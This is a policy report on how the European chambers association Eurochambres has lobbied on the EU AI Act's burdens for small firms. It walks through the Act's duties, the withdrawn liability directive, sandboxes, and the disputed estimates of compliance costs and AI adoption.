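# Eurochambres and the burden of the EU AI Act on small firms

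## What is Eurochambres, and what does the AI Act require of small firms?

Eurochambres is the Brussels-based association of Europe's chambers of commerce and industry. It lobbies the EU institutions for businesses of every trade, most of them small. It has tried to shape the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI, which places duties on firms that make AI systems and on firms that use them. Eurochambres has asked for lower compliance costs, more help for small firms and technical standards they can follow, and in 2026 it also backed a delay. A firm's duties under the Act depend heavily on what it does with AI.

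### The chamber network

UIA's *Association des chambres de commerce et d'industrie européennes (EUROCHAMBRES)* dates the association to 28 February 1958, two months after the European Economic Community came into being. Eurochambres (2024), in a note for a Commission platform on tax, called its founding a direct response to the new Community. Firms belong to local or regional chambers rather than to Eurochambres itself, whose members are national chamber organisations. RCCI's *EUROCHAMBRES*, an undated profile from a Bulgarian chamber, puts the membership at 45, made up of 43 national associations and two transnational bodies.

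Eurochambres usually says, and repeats in its *Position on the Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026), that it represents 1,700 regional and local chambers and more than 20 million businesses, which employ over 120 million people. Over 93% of these businesses are small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). EU law defines an SME as a firm with fewer than 250 staff that also stays under set limits on turnover or balance sheet.

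These numbers are rough. The 2024 note gives the same ones, so they are a standing description rather than a yearly count. The real SME share must also be well above 93%, because 7% of 20 million firms would be 1.4 million large members, far more large firms than Europe has. SMEs make up more than 99% of all firms in the EU, so a body that takes in businesses of every kind will consist almost entirely of small ones, and their share of the membership doesn't show whose views prevail inside it.

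Vladimír Dlouhý, a former Czech economy minister who once led the Czech chamber of commerce, is president of Eurochambres for 2026 and 2027. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reported that his aims for the term include a stronger position with EU decision-makers and fewer administrative hurdles for firms. Lobbying.ie's *Chambers Ireland*, an undated entry in the Irish lobbying register, lists Ben Butters as chief executive. *Transparency*, from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, shows that Butters still represented the association in December 2025, when the heads of several business groups met Sandra Parthie of the EESC.

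The national chambers control the association through a general assembly. At its 2026 session in Malta, the assembly approved the 2025 accounts and an updated budget, according to the Bulgarian national chamber, BCCI. Policy positions also come from the members. The German chamber organisation DIHK, a founding member, writes in *Eurochambres* that German positions enter the association's work through its committees and governing bodies. Surveys are another channel. In November, Teraz.sk's *Eurochambres* (2026) reported on one answered by 40,717 entrepreneurs in 27 countries.

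Eurochambres is a generalist body, and AI is one of many issues it works on. In May 2026, for instance, Dlouhý wrote to the Cypriot industry minister about the extra costs that a planned law on European manufacturing would bring (Paulic, 2026, *Eurochambres warns European preferences and low-carbon requirements will generate additional costs*).

### How chambers differ from other lobbies

In Germany and Austria, the law requires most businesses to belong to a chamber. Elsewhere membership is voluntary, and the voluntary chambers held their own meeting in Malta, according to BCCI. Compulsory membership affects what a chamber can claim, because the chamber has to speak for bakeries, carmakers and software companies at once. An ordinary trade association speaks for one industry, and firms that disagree with its position can leave.

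Eurochambres represents both firms that sell AI and firms that buy it. Both want less paperwork, but some of the paperwork the Act requires of sellers benefits buyers. An employer that buys recruitment software, for example, has good reason to want the maker to test it and write down its limits. A chamber that asks for lighter duties on makers therefore favours some of its members over others, even when it asks in the name of small firms generally. Chamber membership is compulsory for German firms, so paying dues does not mean that a firm endorses what Eurochambres says in Brussels.

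The chambers also lobby separately. Eurochambres (number 0014082722-83) and several of its members have separate entries in the EU Transparency Register, where lobby groups declare their staff and spending. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, two campaign groups that want stricter lobbying rules, collected the largest declarations as of May 2026. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) lists the German chamber organisation DIHK with declared spending of at least €4 million a year, and places Austria's chamber among the 15 biggest spenders that lobby across sectors. The discussion of those 15 does not mention Eurochambres. Because its members also spend their own money on lobbying, Eurochambres's budget would understate what the network can spend.

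All such figures may be inaccurate, because the register is voluntary and registered groups report their own numbers. LobbyControl reports that, after the two campaign groups complained in 2025, the register's staff found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending.

Four other associations appear often beside Eurochambres in debates on the Act:

- BusinessEurope unites national federations of companies and employers, 42 of them according to Agence Europe's *Maciej Witucki succeeds Fredrik Persson as President of BusinessEurope* (2026). It is the heavyweight of the field, with 31 full-time lobbyists and spending of €6.0–6.5 million in 2023, as LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE* (2024) records.
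- SMEunited is the employers' organisation for crafts, trades and SMEs. An older register entry, LobbyFacts' *SMEunited aisbl (SMEunited)*, gives it more than 65 member organisations.
- The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents small firms in the digital sector. Many of them make software, so they tend to meet the Act as sellers.
- DIGITALEUROPE represents the digital industry as a whole. Large technology companies, including American ones, are members alongside national trade associations.

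Their demands on AI overlap with those of Eurochambres, and they sometimes sign joint letters, but a position that one of them takes alone does not represent the others.

### Risk tiers, roles and the two routes to high risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out. The first level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and it takes effect in December 2026. It was added by the AI omnibus, a 2026 law that delays and amends parts of the Act.

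High-risk systems are legal only if they meet heavy requirements. In the tier below, the main duty is to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties under the Act. The European Commission considers most AI systems to pose limited or no risk. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind the best-known chatbots, but few small firms build such models.

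A firm's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, and far more small firms are deployers than providers. Providers of high-risk systems have most of the duties, because they decide how the system works and what data goes into it.

A system can be high-risk in two ways, one of which depends on its use. Annex III of the Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It lists particular uses within each area, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as its example for employment. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but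 it must document its reasoning. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning those that automatically process personal data to assess things such as someone's performance at work or reliability.

The other way an AI system can be high-risk is through EU product law. It is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The Act's duties apply directly for products in Section A of the annex, which in the 2024 text included toys, lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they apply mainly through the product's own law. A small manufacturer can therefore have a high-risk system without thinking of itself as an AI company.

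### Two firms with 50 staff

Suppose that one firm sells garden furniture and uses a chatbot from an outside supplier to answer customers. Another firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Each has 50 staff, which in EU terms just makes it medium-sized. The furniture firm is a deployer in the tier where openness is the main duty, and its list is short:

- Leave the chatbot's notice in place. Article 50 obliges the chatbot's provider to make sure that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. If the furniture firm had commissioned the chatbot and ran it under its own name, it would be the provider and the duty would be its own.
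- See that the staff who work with the chatbot understand it well enough. The 2024 text put this duty of "AI literacy" on every provider and deployer, and the Commission's omnibus proposal set out to soften it.

Under the Act, the firm needs no technical file, registration or check before launch. Data protection and consumer law apply to the chatbot as they do to any other customer service.

The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system. Ranking applicants is a use that Annex III covers, and because the software profiles people the exemption for minor tasks is closed. Before it sells the product, the firm must:

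- identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the result, and repeat this throughout the system's life;
- examine the data for training and testing, including for bias that could lead to discrimination;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give customers instructions that state the system's accuracy and its limits, and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it;
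- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and staff responsibilities;
- carry out a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act, then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.

After the sale, the firm must monitor how the system performs, correct or withdraw it if it doesn't meet the Act's requirements, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. It must also keep the documentation for ten years. The Act gives SMEs some relief, and harmonised European standards should eventually give firms a recognised way to comply.

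Providers of recruitment software do the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside body. Most of the work is in the procedures and documents that the assessment has to examine. A careful software maker would do much of this anyway, though seldom in the form that the Act prescribes, and a firm of 50 people may have nobody whose job it is. The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, so in December 2026 the software firm is still preparing for them.

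The furniture firm can also move up a tier without noticing. If it buys the ranking software for its own hiring, it becomes the deployer of a high-risk system. It must then follow the maker's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its workers and the applicants that it uses the system. It can do little of this well without the maker's documentation. If it instead adapts its customer chatbot to screen applicants, it changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 treats the firm as the provider, with the full list of duties above. A phone assistant that infers callers' emotions from their voices would also be high-risk, and using it to infer the emotions of the firm's own staff at work would be banned except for medical or safety purposes.

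### Stages of the law

- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- August 2024: the Act enters into force, with its duties to apply in stages.
- November 2025: the Commission proposes the AI omnibus.
- June 2026: the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the omnibus.

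## What did Eurochambres ask for while the AI laws were being written, and what did small firms get?

There is little record of what Eurochambres said about the AI Act during the negotiations of 2021 to 2023. Web searches turn up no paper or letter of its own on the Commission's 2021 proposal, although one may exist in the Commission's feedback archive. The association did work on related laws. Eurochambres (2022) supported the aims of the Data Act, a law on access to data, and asked for clear rules that would keep the single market from fragmenting. Its most detailed known statement on AI from those years is about liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm.

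### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Act sets out what firms must do before anything goes wrong. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to deal with claims afterwards. It covered claims based on someone's fault rather than on a contract.

Suppose the software that balances the load on a local power grid fails, and a bakery loses everything in its freezers. The bakery has no contract with the software's maker. Under ordinary fault rules, the bakery must show that the maker did something wrong, that this made the software fail, and that the failure spoiled the stock. Most of the evidence for the first two points is in the maker's files.

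The directive offered the bakery two kinds of help. Under Article 3, a court could order firms to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and if a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Under Article 4, the court could then presume that the breach had led to the system's faulty output. The bakery would still have to show that the output caused its loss, and the maker could rebut both presumptions.

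In *European Commission’s proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), dated 2 March, Eurochambres welcomed the attempt to harmonise liability rules for AI. Common rules would spare AI developers from dealing with different national ones. They would also help businesses harmed by AI, because the EU's product liability law lets only natural persons claim. Eurochambres also liked the choice of a directive because it leaves more to national law than a regulation does.

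Most of the paper consists of objections, and disclosure drew the heaviest criticism. Article 3 was open to "potential claimants", people who were considering a lawsuit but had not yet brought one. Eurochambres argued that most national systems have no such stage before a trial, and it expected abusive requests that would cost firms money. It asked for several limits:

- Only people with a concrete and identifiable interest could request evidence, and only after contacting the firm that holds it.
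- The firm would have a set period to answer before the request counted as refused.
- Legislators should consider letting courts order disclosure from the defendant alone, and the evidence should concern only the system suspected of causing the damage.
- The law would say more exactly when a claim is "plausible" and which evidence is "relevant".

The draft required courts to protect trade secrets, but Eurochambres found this safeguard too vague for something so important. It suggested a separate article with stricter protection, which would also cover security information such as access controls. It also wanted the law to specify how a firm could appeal against a disclosure order and whether an appeal would suspend the order.

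Eurochambres also objected to the wording of Article 4. Under many national laws, whether a defendant broke a rule and whether it was to blame are separate questions. The directive's presumption about withheld evidence seemed to concern only the broken rule, yet Article 4 called it a presumption of "fault". Eurochambres feared that this would make liability considerably stricter, perhaps unintentionally, and proposed replacement wording. It was also sceptical about extending the presumption to systems that are not high-risk, because their makers might in effect have to keep records that the AI Act does not require.

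The directive took its definitions of "AI system", "high-risk", "provider" and "user" from the AI Act, which was not yet law. In March 2023 the Parliament was still working out its position on the Act. A wider list of high-risk systems would have exposed more firms to disclosure orders, and a wider definition of "provider" would have let claimants sue more firms. Eurochambres therefore called its assessment provisional and reserved the right to change it.

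It also asked for a way to identify the right defendant early, because a firm that changes a system's purpose can become a provider alongside the original maker. That request is hard to reconcile with limiting disclosure to the defendant, because a bakery that can't tell whether the maker, the grid operator or some other firm was at fault may need evidence from all of them before it knows whom to sue.

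Eurochambres accepted that many victims of AI would be businesses, but most of its amendments would have helped defendants. Its one sentence on SMEs and start-ups warned against burdening them disproportionately, and it proposed no lighter rule for them. The amendments would have helped large software companies too, but small developers still had reason to want them, because answering a groundless request takes a much bigger share of a small firm's budget.

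The directive never became law. The Spanish Chamber of Commerce's event report *Training Seminar* (2024) shows that Ibán García del Blanco, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, still expected negotiations in the following parliamentary term. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

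AI developers thus avoided the disclosure orders that Eurochambres had criticised, but businesses harmed by AI did not get the help it had welcomed. A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. Like the old directive, it allows only natural persons to claim, so the bakery could not use it to recover the value of its stock, though the baker could claim for an injury.

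### What other business groups asked for

Other business groups did publish their views on the 2021 proposal, and their papers show what small firms' representatives wanted at the time.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance responded on the day of the proposal in a paper titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It welcomed both strict rules for high-risk AI and room to experiment in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test systems under a regulator's guidance.

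A more critical paper followed in August, Small Business Standards' *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021). Small Business Standards represents SMEs in the writing of technical standards, with part of its funding from the Commission, and DIGITAL SME supplied the detailed comments. The paper argued that the definition of AI took in statistical methods that insurers and lenders had used for decades. It called the demand for "error-free" and "complete" data unrealistic. It also asked for:

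- fines in proportion to a firm's size;
- free access to the standards, and a part for SMEs in writing them;
- at least 40% SME participation in a planned expert group;
- a fuller estimate of what conformity assessment would cost.

Small Business Standards, though, wanted stricter rules on chatbots and deepfakes than the Commission had proposed, because a firm could hide the required notice in its terms of business.

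BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) likewise called the definition too broad. BusinessEurope wanted the Act to regulate high-risk uses only where existing law left a clear gap, and sandboxes to be obligatory, with effective access for SMEs. In February 2023 BusinessEurope, but not Eurochambres, was one of the 14 signatories of EuroCommerce's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), which urged the Parliament to limit the high-risk list to uses that are "truly high-risk".

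In its own paper on the 2021 proposal, the German chambers' association DIHK argued that AI systems should be classified by their actual risk and that firms' paperwork should be kept as low as possible. It returned to these demands before the final negotiations, in *Zu den Trilogverhandlungen zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI-Act)* (2023).

The 2024 Act met some of these demands. It dropped the list of techniques that had made the definition so broad, and it requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". It also obliges every member state to provide a sandbox. It contains no 40% quota for SMEs and no promise of free standards. Credit scoring stayed on the high-risk list, and the final text dropped the 2021 proposal's exemption for small providers that put a credit-scoring system into service for their own use. Many governments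 and lobby groups pushed for the changes that did happen, so no single association can take credit for them.

### The reliefs for SMEs

SMEs must still meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but the Act makes some of these requirements cheaper for them to meet and reduces the penalty for not complying.

The maximum fines are much lower for SMEs. For breaches of most high-risk duties, Article 99 sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. A software firm with a turnover of €8 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €240,000. Under the rule for large companies, it would be €15 million, nearly twice the firm's annual sales. For banned practices, the two figures are €35 million and 7%, so the same firm's maximum fine is €560,000.

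Article 11 lets SMEs submit their technical documentation in a simplified way. The Commission has to draw up a short form for small and micro firms, and outside assessors must accept it. The form saves writing time, but the firm still needs test results and knowledge of its data to fill it in. The 2024 text also let some microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff) run a simpler quality management system.

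SMEs also pay lower fees for conformity assessment, in proportion to their size and market. The discount helps only firms that need an outside assessor, and many high-risk systems do not require one, as the European Commission noted in a written answer to the Parliament. A maker of recruitment software, for example, does not need an outside assessor. The discount matters more to makers of regulated products such as medical devices.

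Guidance reaches the most firms. Member states must run training for SMEs and give them a channel for questions about the Act, while the Commission's AI Office provides templates and a single information platform. A furniture shop that only uses a chatbot can benefit from this guidance and from the lower fines. The other reliefs are for providers, so they don't help most small firms.

### How a sandbox works

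The sandbox is the Act's most ambitious offer to small developers. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. *Regulatory sandboxes under the draft EU artificial intelligence act* (Pošćić and Martinović, 2022) links it to an old problem in regulating technology. A technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology may be too entrenched to change. A sandbox lets the regulator learn about a system before it goes on sale.

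The maker of recruitment software might use one if it doubts that its tests for bias are good enough. It would go through four steps:

1. **Application.** The firm applies to the national authority. Common EU rules, whose subjects the European Commission's *Article 58* page lists, govern eligibility and selection. The authority must decide within three months. SMEs that qualify get priority and take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs.
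2. **Plan.** The firm and the authority agree in writing on what the firm will test, by what method, for how long and with what safeguards.
3. **Testing.** The firm develops and tests the system while the authority advises it on the law. The plan can include tests with real users. If a serious risk appears that the firm cannot reduce, the authority can stop the tests.
4. **Exit.** The results go into an exit report, which is meant to speed up access to the market, as the German regulator explains in the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Outside assessors and supervisors must take the report into account in the firm's favour. The firm still has to complete its conformity assessment.

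During the tests, authorities may not fine the firm for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows their guidance in good faith (Article 57, reproduced in *CHAPTER VI*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition). The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for them took an active part and gave guidance on compliance.

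The firm stays liable for damage to third parties. If the recruitment software wrongly rejects real applicants during a test, they can sue for compensation under applicable EU or national liability law. The withdrawn directive would have set common rules for some of these claims.

In April 2025, Luxembourg's chambers of commerce and of skilled trades gave their opinion on the bill that applies the AI Act there (Chambre de Commerce and Chambre des Métiers, *Avis commun*, 2025). They asked for clear national rules on liability for sandbox experiments, because EU law has none. They also wanted tests to be cheap and short, with help in writing the plan and strict confidentiality for business models and algorithms. The chamber of commerce is a member of Eurochambres, and its concern for secrecy is similar to that in the 2023 paper on liability, but the two chambers wrote only on their own behalf.

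They also hoped that Luxembourg would attract firms from outside the EU by offering better terms than EU rules require. Marcelin warns that with such competition, developers might choose the least demanding sandbox and enforcement could become uneven. Cheap entry and help with paperwork need not weaken supervision, but very short tests could if they left the authority too little time to find problems.

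Money and staff are another difficulty. The Chambre de Commerce and Chambre des Métiers noted that Luxembourg's data protection authority, which is to host the sandbox, expected to need eight more staff in 2025 and three in 2026. Its planned training budget for 2025 was €2,475. The study *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists capacity as one of three challenges for the whole scheme, along with coordination between countries and the scheme's appeal to providers.

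### Few sandboxes and a later deadline

Only Spain had a sandbox running in August 2025, according to a tally by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had announced plans, and 16 had not said what they would do. These figures cover 26 of the 27 member states, and more sandboxes may have opened since. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on that experience in the guidelines it published for other firms in December 2025.

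The common EU rules for the sandboxes were also late. The European Commission published a draft only in December 2025, eight months before the sandboxes were due to open. The draft would focus the sandboxes on questions where the law is uncertain, so a firm that only wants help with routine paperwork might not get in.

The 2024 Act required every country to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026. The duties for most high-risk uses were to start on the same day, so firms in a country that opened its sandbox on the deadline could not have used it to prepare. The AI omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027 and also postponed the high-risk duties. Countries may still share a sandbox, which could suit small states with few specialists.

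The omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. The sandbox would admit only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Few small firms make either kind. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox.

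## What does compliance cost a small firm, and does it hold back the use of AI?

In March 2026 Eurochambres and 47 other business associations signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter to the EU's legislators containing the most specific cost figures Eurochambres is known to have endorsed. According to the signatories, an SME that develops a high-risk AI system could pay up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 in each later year. They add that other studies put the initial cost at €600,000, including certification and staff, and that SMEs would lose 30–40% of their profit.

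### The source of the €319,000

A footnote attributes the €319,000 figure to the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, but the assessment's sections on compliance costs and SMEs give much smaller sums. The Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000–7,000 on compliance for a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, plus €3,000–7,500 if an outside body has to check it.

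The Commission took these estimates from a longer work, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for it. The contractors listed the tasks that five requirements would create, estimated how many minutes an average firm would need, and priced the time at €32 an hour. They then added outside services and part-time staff. For one system worth €170,000, they arrived at these costs:

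- training data: €2,763
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The total is €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. The contractors lowered this to €18,629 to account for work that firms already do. The Commission lowered it further, to about €10,000, by leaving out human oversight, because the deployer pays for it, and robustness, because a firm has to make its product work anyway. The Commission also assumed that firms would do a third of the remaining work without a law.

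Companies that the contractors consulted thought €32 an hour was too low, but the contractors kept it because it was the EU average for the sector. Doubling the cost of all staff time would raise the total from €29,277 to about €53,000, still a sixth of €319,000.

The larger figure must therefore include something else, most likely a quality management system. Setting up a new one costs €193,000–330,000, and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year, according to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The €319,000 falls near the top of the set-up range. The €150,000 a year is harder to explain. The footnote gives no source for it, and on the contractors' figures, maintaining the quality management system plus the full yearly cost of one AI system comes to only about €100,700.

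The Commission deliberately left out the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought including it would be "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had one. This is a fair assumption for makers of medical devices, because the law on devices requires them to have such a system. The joint statement is largely about manufacturers of this kind, so its main cost figure fits them badly.

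A young software company is more likely to start from nothing. The contractors warned that the one-off expense "may deter new entrants from developing high-risk AI systems". The Commission still concluded from their work that the Act "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs", but conceded that the costs might discourage some SMEs at the margin.

### The source of the €600,000

The higher figure is based on interviews in *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) with 23 organisations, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations came from many industries and had between 5 and 4,000 employees, so the sample is too small and varied to give an average cost for SMEs.

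The authors also have an interest in how strict the rules are. Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, which published the study with the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. Linda Jäck works for that institute. Kilian also runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems and employs Dominik Ebel. These interests partly conflict, because AI developers and their investors gain from lighter rules, while a testing company gains customers from strict ones.

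The cost figures came from different firms:

- Some providers expected to pay about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, and to spend 10–20% of management's time on standards.
- A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000.
- Legal technology firms gave annual costs of €200,000–300,000.

Kilian and colleagues summed this up as €100,000–300,000 a year. The €600,000 comes from adding the figures together, as Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, did the day after the joint statement. A footnote to her article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), lists €300,000 for operations, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

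No firm in the study reported that total, which adds together costs from different companies. It probably counts staff twice, since a legal technology firm's annual compliance cost would normally include its staff. Two of the three amounts are also annual, so they don't belong in an "initial" cost.

The joint statement's footnote counts different costs: staff, certification and management time. Staff and certification come to about €300,000, so management time would have to be worth another €300,000 to bring the total to about €600,000. If compliance takes 10–20% of managers' time, the firm's management payroll would have to be €1.5–3 million, far more than most start-ups pay.

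The interviews are still useful evidence. Firms that had tried to plan for the Act expected six-figure costs, many times the Commission's estimate per system. These were partly guesses, because the standards that will specify the required tests and documents did not exist yet. Kilian and colleagues also expected firms outside the high-risk tier to take on the cost of following the high-risk rules voluntarily, to reassure customers and limit their liability.

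### The loss of 30–40% of profit

The joint statement gives no turnover or profit margin, so readers can't check the percentage. The figure matches an older calculation by the German MEP Axel Voss in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), which assumes an SME with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. A quality management system costing €400,000 would use up 40% of that firm's €1 million profit. At €319,000 the share would be 32%, so these two costs produce the range of 30–40%.

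The signatories, however, apply the 30–40% range to the €600,000, which would be 60% of the same firm's profit. The firm would need a profit of €1.5–2 million for €600,000 to fall within that range.

Voss called €10 million the turnover of the average European SME. In EU law, that is the upper limit for a "small" firm, and most SMEs are far below it. The European Commission put the average SME's value added (sales minus the goods and services it buys in) at €174,000 a year. A firm of that size could not pay €319,000 out of its profits. For the larger firm in Voss's example, the loss would be real but temporary, because it sets up the system only once. In later years, the cost would be €150,000, or 15% of its profit.

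### The dispute over €31 billion

Voss's figures of €400,000 and €10 million both appear in a 2021 study by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the American technology policy institute ITIF. Its author, Ben Mueller, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. In September 2021, CEPS replied that Mueller had misused its work.

CEPS suspected that Mueller had multiplied its 17% by all expected investment in AI. The numbers bear this out. In the contractors' high-growth forecast, EU investment for 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. The method has two faults:

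- It charges every AI system with costs that fall mainly on high-risk ones. The contractors assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk.
- It assumes that firms do none of the required work already.

With both corrected, the same forecast gives about €2.4 billion over the five years. The 10% was an assumption, and the contractors wrote that the true share was unknown. Mueller also calculated that sectors making up 35% of the economy were high-risk. That share is too high, because the Act covers only particular uses within a sector, but even it would give only about €8.5 billion.

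CEPS also objected to Mueller's claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. It thought he had added the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to a year's maintenance. Tech Monitor reported that a Commission official called the claim false. Mueller defended the figure by saying it included a quality management system, which is reasonable for a firm that doesn't have one.

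The €31 billion figure is still cited despite the dispute over it. It is in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's 2026 article, although the text gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year. Intellera (2022), an Italian consultancy, based its calculation for SMEs on the same contractors' study, so its result is not independent confirmation. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that the contractors' study calculates the total cost of compliance, which does not show whether SMEs suffer disproportionately.

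### What different firms would pay over three years

A provider would pay €769,000 to set up compliance and maintain it for three years, according to the joint statement's figures. The cost depends heavily on the firm's starting point and role.

| Firm | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, joint statement's figures | €319,000 + 3 × €150,000 | €769,000 |
| Provider without a quality management system, CEPS's figures | €193,000–330,000 + 3 × (€71,400 + €29,277) | €495,000–632,000 |
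| Provider that already has one, joint statement's figures | 3 × €150,000 | €450,000 |
| Provider that already has one, CEPS's figures | 3 × €29,277 | €88,000 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, Commission's figures | 3 × €5,000–8,000 | €15,000–24,000 |

The third row treats the whole €319,000 as the cost of setting up the quality management system. If the €150,000 also includes €71,400 for maintaining it, a firm that already pays for maintenance would face about €236,000 in new costs. The figure in the fourth row is a little too low, because an existing system needs changes before it meets the Act, and nobody in this debate has estimated the cost of those changes. All the estimates leave out the final law's reliefs for SMEs.

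The recruitment software maker from the earlier example belongs in the second row if it has no quality management system. It would then spend roughly €500,000–630,000, which is a lot for a firm of 50 people. The furniture firm with a customer chatbot would pay almost nothing. If it bought the recruitment software for its own hiring, overseeing the software would take about a tenth of one employee's time, according to the Commission's estimate.

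Deployers may also pay indirectly, because the Commission expected developers to pass on their costs. A software firm with 100 customers would have to charge each about €2,100 more a year to recover €632,000 over three years.

### The Commission's SME Test

The SME Test is the part of a European Commission impact assessment that examines effects on small firms. For the AI Act, the Commission concluded that the "vast majority of SMEs would not be affected at all", because the main duties apply only to high-risk systems. It estimated that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, but made this estimate before legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses.

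This does not rule out a bill of €500,000 for some firms. Most SMEs do not develop AI, and most of those that do are outside the high-risk tier, so the average cost across all SMEs would be tiny even though a few pay a lot.

The test also acknowledged that small providers would be hit harder than large ones, because they spread fixed costs over fewer products and customers. Even €6,000–7,000 is 9–10% of the yearly value added of an average firm with fewer than ten staff. Ireland's enterprise department relied on the Commission's findings in its own *Artificial Intelligence Act SME Test* (2025), yet it ticked "no" when asked whether SMEs were likely to feel a greater impact than other companies.

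Eurochambres has criticised the way the Commission uses the test. Together with BusinessEurope and SMEunited, it reviewed 23 impact assessments from various policy fields. BusinessEurope's *European Commission still not consistently SME-proofing new legislation* (2024) reports that only 56% of the assessments quantified the effect on SMEs, and only 30% of the legislative initiatives had a separate chapter for the test. However, 80% represented the views of SMEs fairly.

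The AI Act's assessment would pass both formal checks, because it has a separate section on SMEs and gives a cost per system. But it leaves out the largest single cost for a new provider, and neither check would reveal that.

### What surveys say about the use of AI

Eurochambres does not appear to have surveyed firms about the AI Act or their use of AI. Its main source of data is an annual economic survey. For the 2025 edition, 41,941 firms in 27 countries answered six multiple-choice questions in autumn 2024. Five were about sales, exports, staff, investment and confidence. In the sixth, firms could choose up to three challenges from a list of six. "Regulatory burden" came third, up from fourth a year earlier, behind labour costs and a lack of skilled workers.

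The survey had no question about which regulation was the burden. Eurochambres traced most of the new administrative costs to environmental and social rules. On AI, it recommended more data, research and access to sandboxes in the same report. The survey shows that firms worry about regulation in general, but not whether they worry about the AI Act.

Small firms use AI less than large ones. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten staff used it in 2025, including 17% of small firms and 55% of large ones. The European Central Bank's survey of December 2025 gives much higher figures because it also counts experiments and very occasional use. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that 87% of large firms and 60% of those with fewer than ten staff used AI in some way. Only about 7% of firms used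 it significantly, and this share hardly varied with size.

The central bank also asked firms that used AI little or not at all for their reasons:

| Reason | SMEs | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of AI skills | 24% | 26% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 20% | 8% |
| Incompatible software or equipment | 17% | 23% |
| Data, privacy and ethical concerns | 16% | 23% |

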